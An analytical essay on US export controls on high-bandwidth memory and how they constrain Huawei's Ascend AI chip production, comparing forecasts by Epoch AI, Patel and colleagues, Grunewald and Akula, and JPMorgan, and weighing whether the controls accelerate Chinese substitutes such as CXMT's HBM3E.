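Packaging does affect Huawei's output in another way, because a failed package usually wastes the memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of finished Ascend packages work. At that rate, Huawei uses ten memory stacks for every working chip that contains eight. If 95 percent worked, Huawei could make almost a fifth more chips from the same memory.

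### Foreign machines on Chinese packaging lines

Chinese packagers still use many foreign machines. Making an interposer or a vertical stack involves etching deep holes through silicon, filling them with copper, grinding the wafer thin and bonding the pieces together. Epoch AI finds that American export controls cover the machines for filling the holes and some of those for etching them, but few of the other machines.

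The uncontrolled machines come largely from allied countries. EV Group of Austria and SUSS MicroTec of Germany make bonding and alignment equipment, DISCO of Japan makes grinders, and Besi of the Netherlands leads in machines that bond individual dies to a wafer. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

Allied governments could therefore restrict much more of the equipment than they do now. New restrictions would have little effect on SJ's existing lines unless they also covered repairs and spare parts, but they could slow the building of new ones. Chinese toolmakers are working on replacements, and Naura showed its own bonding machine in March 2026.

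Huawei's plans will make packaging harder. The company aims to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, for a fourfold gain by 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's manufacturing process to fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area over that time, so most of the gain would have to come from bigger dies or more dies in each package. TSMC plans to make packages in 2028 that are more than twice as large as its biggest in 2026, and SJ may struggle to keep up. Packaging could then limit Huawei's best chips even if SJ has plenty of capacity for simpler ones.

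### Thirteen million stacks

BIS announced its control on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. The rule restricts stacks with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the rate at which a stack moves data divided by the area it covers. An HBM2E stack, already an old type in 2024, moves about 460 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 4. BIS said that every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit.

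Patel and colleagues describe the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. That can't be right, and if it were, it would be hard to explain why most of the memory Chinese companies rushed to buy was HBM2E.

The HBM control applies to stacks sold separately. Finished processors that contain HBM fall under the processor rules instead, so the HBM in a licensed H200 can legally enter China. The control is therefore aimed mainly at China's ability to make its own AI chips.

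Grunewald and Akula (2026) report in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that American officials had been signalling the control for nine months, which gave Chinese companies plenty of warning. They say Huawei and Baidu bought six million stacks from Samsung in that time, in addition to the seven million that went to China in the final month. Patel and colleagues also give a total of 13 million but attribute 11.4 million to direct sales by Samsung and the rest to other suppliers and routes. The two accounts may rely on some of the same research, so their agreement on the total isn't strong confirmation.

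Samsung had so much HBM to sell because it had failed to win enough orders from Western AI chip designers, so the Chinese stockpile consisted largely of memory that Nvidia didn't want.

The number of chips that a stockpile allows is:

Chips = stacks × share of packages that work / stacks per chip

Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would make about 1.6 million chips. Both accounts give this number, which assumes no packaging losses. If 80 percent of packages work, it falls to 1.3 million, and at 70 percent, which Grunewald and Akula assume elsewhere, it falls to 1.1 million. Epoch AI gives a range of one to two million, depending partly on which chips Huawei makes.

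The stockpile delayed the control's effect by about a year. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI more recently estimated that Huawei began 2026 with enough for about 430,000 more 910Cs and would use it all by the end of the year. Some foreign HBM still reaches China through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the usual price, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

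That price difference suggests that the control is having an effect. The price of Chinese AI chips is weaker evidence. Reuters also reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026, but memory had become more expensive everywhere by then.

### Chinese HBM at the end of 2026

No neutral country makes HBM, so Huawei depends mostly on what Chinese companies can make once its foreign stocks run out. Downing (2026) reports in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026.

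CXMT is the closest. It had planned to launch HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, in the first half of 2026, but it hadn't placed orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. It then moved on to HBM3E, and The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first to report that CXMT was making it in small quantities.

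At the end of October, two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. CXMT didn't comment, and the plans weren't public, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to get the same number of good chips. But the difference in skill may be smaller than it sounds, because a stack fails if any of its layers fails. If each layer in a 12-layer stack has a 97 percent chance of working, about 69 percent of stacks work, compared with only 28 percent if each layer's chance is 90 percent. So if the reported yields are for finished stacks, fairly small improvements at each step could raise CXMT's yield a lot.

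Even CXMT's good HBM3E stacks performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests, according to one of Reuters' sources, and would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. Chinese designers would have little reason to buy them if they could get the foreign version. But Popa (2026) notes in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that they are short of memory, and that the supply of chips has tightened enough that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations.

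The global memory shortage gives CXMT money to spend on HBM technology. Its revenue was 269 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than eight times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). But the shortage also raises the cost of every spoiled HBM wafer, because CXMT could have used that wafer for ordinary DRAM, which it already makes well and which sells at very high prices. Without government pressure, CXMT might prefer to make less HBM.

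Huawei, meanwhile, sells chips with memory under its own brand names, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0. It calls this memory its own HBM but hasn't named the manufacturer. The two Ascend 950 chips use different kinds:

| | Ascend 910C (2025) | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB, or 96 GB in a smaller version |
| Speed of memory | About 3.2 TB per second | 1.6 TB per second | 4 TB per second |
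| Likely type | Foreign HBM | Similar to phone memory | HBM |

Epoch AI doubts that the memory in Huawei's 950PR is HBM. In a picture that appears to show the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM. Its speed is also closer to that of LPDDR, a cheaper memory that is common in phones and that CXMT makes in large amounts. Huawei recommends the 950PR for the stage when an AI model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed than writing the answer.

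The 950DT needs real HBM, and Epoch AI thinks most of it comes from CXMT and XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan. South China Morning Post's *Huawei, chip maker Wuhan Xinxin develop high bandwidth memory chips* reported that Huawei and XMC both denied in 2024 that they were developing HBM together. They may have changed their plans since, or they may have denied it to avoid attention from American officials, so the denial doesn't settle who supplies Huawei now.

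A count of missing HBM stacks overstates the leverage from the control. For the 950PR, Huawei found an alternative, so it still has chips to sell, but they have half the memory speed of the 910C. China's loss is that these chips do some work more slowly and can't do other work economically.

### Estimates of China's AI chip output

Epoch AI and Patel et al. agree that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 vary much more, partly because they include different kinds of memory.

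Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and assumed that Huawei would have no more foreign HBM. Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese companies to make about seven million stacks, enough for 600,000 chips if each chip uses eight stacks and 70 percent of packages work. Grunewald and Akula call the stacks "dies", but their calculation works only if they mean whole stacks.

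Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, the same number the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei expected to ship. About 750,000 of these are 950PRs without HBM. Another 510,000 use foreign HBM, mostly from the old stockpile, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

JPMorgan counted processor dies instead. According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, the bank expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 600,000 to 650,000 large dies for Huawei in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. Each 910C needs two dies, so the 2026 output would be enough for about 400,000 of them.

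| Forecast for 2026 | AI chips | What limits output |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 from Huawei | Chinese HBM |
| Grunewald and Akula | 600,000 from all Chinese designers | Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 from Huawei | Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million from Huawei | All the memory that Huawei can get |
| JPMorgan | About 400,000 910C equivalents from Huawei | Processor dies made in China |

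None of these forecasts treats packaging capacity as the limit.

Patel et al. and Epoch AI give similar numbers of chips with Chinese HBM, but they assume different amounts of memory. The smaller 950DT has only four stacks, so Epoch AI's 240,000 chips need about 1.2 million stacks, allowing for packaging losses. Even that may be too many, because CXMT could hardly have supplied most of those stacks by December if it began limited production of HBM3E only in the last months of the year. Grunewald and Akula's figure of seven million now looks far too high.

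Chip counts are also a poor guide to computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while the 5.9 million chips it expects from Nvidia in 2026 are equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore about a quarter of Nvidia's by number but less than 4 percent by computing power. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together, but its less mature software probably offsets some of that gain.

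### What Huawei would have got without the control

Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. If the export control caused the whole difference, it would have reduced Huawei's 2026 output by at least 4.7 million chips. But HBM was scarce worldwide that year, so Huawei might not have been able to buy all it wanted even if the sales had been legal.

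Huawei would have needed 640 million gigabytes of HBM for five million 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026. If most of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips carry 288 gigabytes, as the B300 does, the world makes about 3.3 billion gigabytes that year, and Huawei would have needed almost a fifth of it.

How much China would have received depends on how sellers divide a short supply. For memory in general, buyers typically secured 60 to 70 percent of what they had sought for 2027. A large new order from China would have reduced that share somewhat.

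| How sellers treat Huawei | Share of its order filled | 910Cs that the control prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei outbids other buyers | All | 4.7 million |
| All buyers get the same share | About 60% | 2.8 million |
| Existing customers come first | Almost none | Almost none |

In the middle case, the export control would account for about 60 percent of Huawei's chip shortfall and the global shortage for the other 40 percent.

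Huawei's past purchases suggest it would have been fairly successful at buying HBM, since Samsung sold to Chinese buyers in bulk until the last day it was legal. Chinese companies have also been willing to pay several times the normal price. But Samsung no longer has a large stock of HBM that other customers don't want. In the second quarter of 2026, it had 33 percent of world HBM revenue, according to Counterpoint figures cited by Reuters, and was already selling the next generation, HBM4. To serve Huawei, Samsung would have had to divert HBM from AI chip designers elsewhere, or production capacity from ordinary DRAM, which was selling at record prices. The middle case therefore seems more likely than either extreme.

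All three cases assume that Huawei could have got everything else it needed for five million chips, which is doubtful. At 20 packages per wafer, five million 910Cs would require about 250,000 wafers a year, about nine times the rough estimate of SJ's capacity in 2024. That is also two-thirds of the roughly 370,000 wafers that DIGITIMES expected all packagers other than TSMC, including American and Taiwanese companies, to process in 2026.

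Packaging hasn't held Huawei back, partly because Huawei ran out of memory first. If SJ had tripled its capacity since 2024, it could package around 1.7 million 910Cs a year. With unlimited HBM, Huawei would have reached that limit well before five million. Chinese packagers would presumably have built more lines if they had expected more memory, but they couldn't have increased their capacity ninefold in a year or two.

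Processor dies might have run out even sooner. If JPMorgan was right, Huawei could have made only about 400,000 910Cs from Chinese dies in 2026, even with unlimited memory. The HBM control would then have prevented perhaps 100,000 to 150,000 of them. Patel and colleagues think SMIC can make far more dies. They argue that a million Ascend dies would take only a small part of its advanced capacity, and that Huawei also had 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for it despite the export rules.

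Epoch AI's figures suggest that JPMorgan was too pessimistic. They include about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, each with two dies of about 400 square millimetres. That is equivalent to 1.2 million dies of 700 square millimetres, the size JPMorgan used, and nearly 50% more than the bank expected. But it is still far fewer than the ten million dies needed for five million 910Cs, whose dies are larger than the 950's.

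Given realistic limits on packaging and dies, the control probably prevented the production of several hundred thousand to somewhat over a million HBM-equipped chips in 2026. The 750,000 950PRs, which have slower memory, replaced many of them. The loss is large for a company that made 800,000 chips the year before, but much smaller than 4.7 million. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because nobody outside the companies knows how much SMIC and SJ could have produced.

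### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Critics of the HBM control argue that it creates the Chinese industry it is meant to prevent. If Huawei could buy better and cheaper memory from South Korea, CXMT would have trouble finding customers for its HBM, which costs more and performs worse. Because the control blocks those purchases, Chinese designers have to test CXMT's HBM, help fix its faults and pay for its early production. Their orders give CXMT the manufacturing experience it needs to improve.

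The memory evidence supports this at least in part. CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese designers and is starting production at a yield that would be very hard to justify in an open market. Chinese toolmakers now also have a reason to make HBM equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that Naura and two smaller companies are developing machines to assemble the stacks.

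But Chinese companies were working on HBM before the December 2024 HBM control. CXMT had made samples with Tongfu by May 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions* reported that a group of companies led by Huawei, with government support, was already aiming to mass-produce the older HBM2 by 2026. The HBM control can't have caused these projects, but the American chip controls of October 2022 may have, and companies could also see that more controls were likely.

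Research spending is also inconclusive. Huawei's rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before the United States blacklisted it, to 179.7 billion in 2024, or from 14 to 21 percent of revenue. That fits the critics' argument, but the company's research spending had already grown two and a half times in the four years before the blacklisting. CXMT spent about 6.3 billion yuan on research in 2024, 50 percent more than in 2022, but it had been trying to catch up with Samsung since its founding in 2016 and would have spent heavily anyway.

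Spending on factories changed more sharply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion worth in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer. Huawei would have had little reason to do this if it could still order freely from TSMC. Much of the money went to foreign toolmakers, though, so it built up Chinese chipmaking faster than Chinese toolmaking.

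Company statements give mixed evidence on how much American restrictions explain China's work on packaging and memory. In September 2025, Huawei announced that future Ascends would use its own memory, which it would hardly have needed if it could buy SK Hynix's. But SJ pointed to the boom in AI and the digital economy when it announced $700 million of new financing, in a statement reproduced in MCADCafe's *SJSemi closed $700M new financing to further boost its Advanced Packaging projects*. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) links SJ's share listing to both that boom and American restrictions. A Chinese packager would probably be growing quickly in these years under any American policy, though it would have fewer orders from Huawei if TSMC could still make Huawei's chips.

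Patel and colleagues accept that China is determined to replace foreign chips but draw the opposite conclusion from the critics. They argue that China had this goal before the controls and will pursue it whatever the United States sells, so foreign HBM would only help Huawei until Chinese memory is ready. They seem right about the government's aims but are less convincing about private buyers, who choose the better product when they can. According to Epoch AI, Chinese AI companies still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

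The controls probably speed up China's development of HBM, but they may still be worthwhile. If a control brings forward a good Chinese substitute from, say, 2032 to 2029, it also reduces China's supply in the years before 2029. Whether it is worth imposing depends on how much those years matter to the government imposing it, and on whether that government can slow the substitute by other means.

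For HBM, the other means is mainly control of chipmaking tools. CXMT relies on ASML's scanners and on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Grunewald and Akula report that CXMT isn't on the American list that would bar most of these sales, partly because Japan lobbied on Tokyo Electron's behalf. They cite an analysis estimating that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM until 2026 or 2027. To keep expanding after that, it would need more foreign tools or good Chinese ones.

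If it gets them, the HBM control will matter less. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and expects this to fall to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, because TSMC can make much denser processors than SMIC can. Huawei would then have less trouble getting memory but more trouble making processors good enough to justify using it, so the lithography controls would constrain it more than the HBM control.
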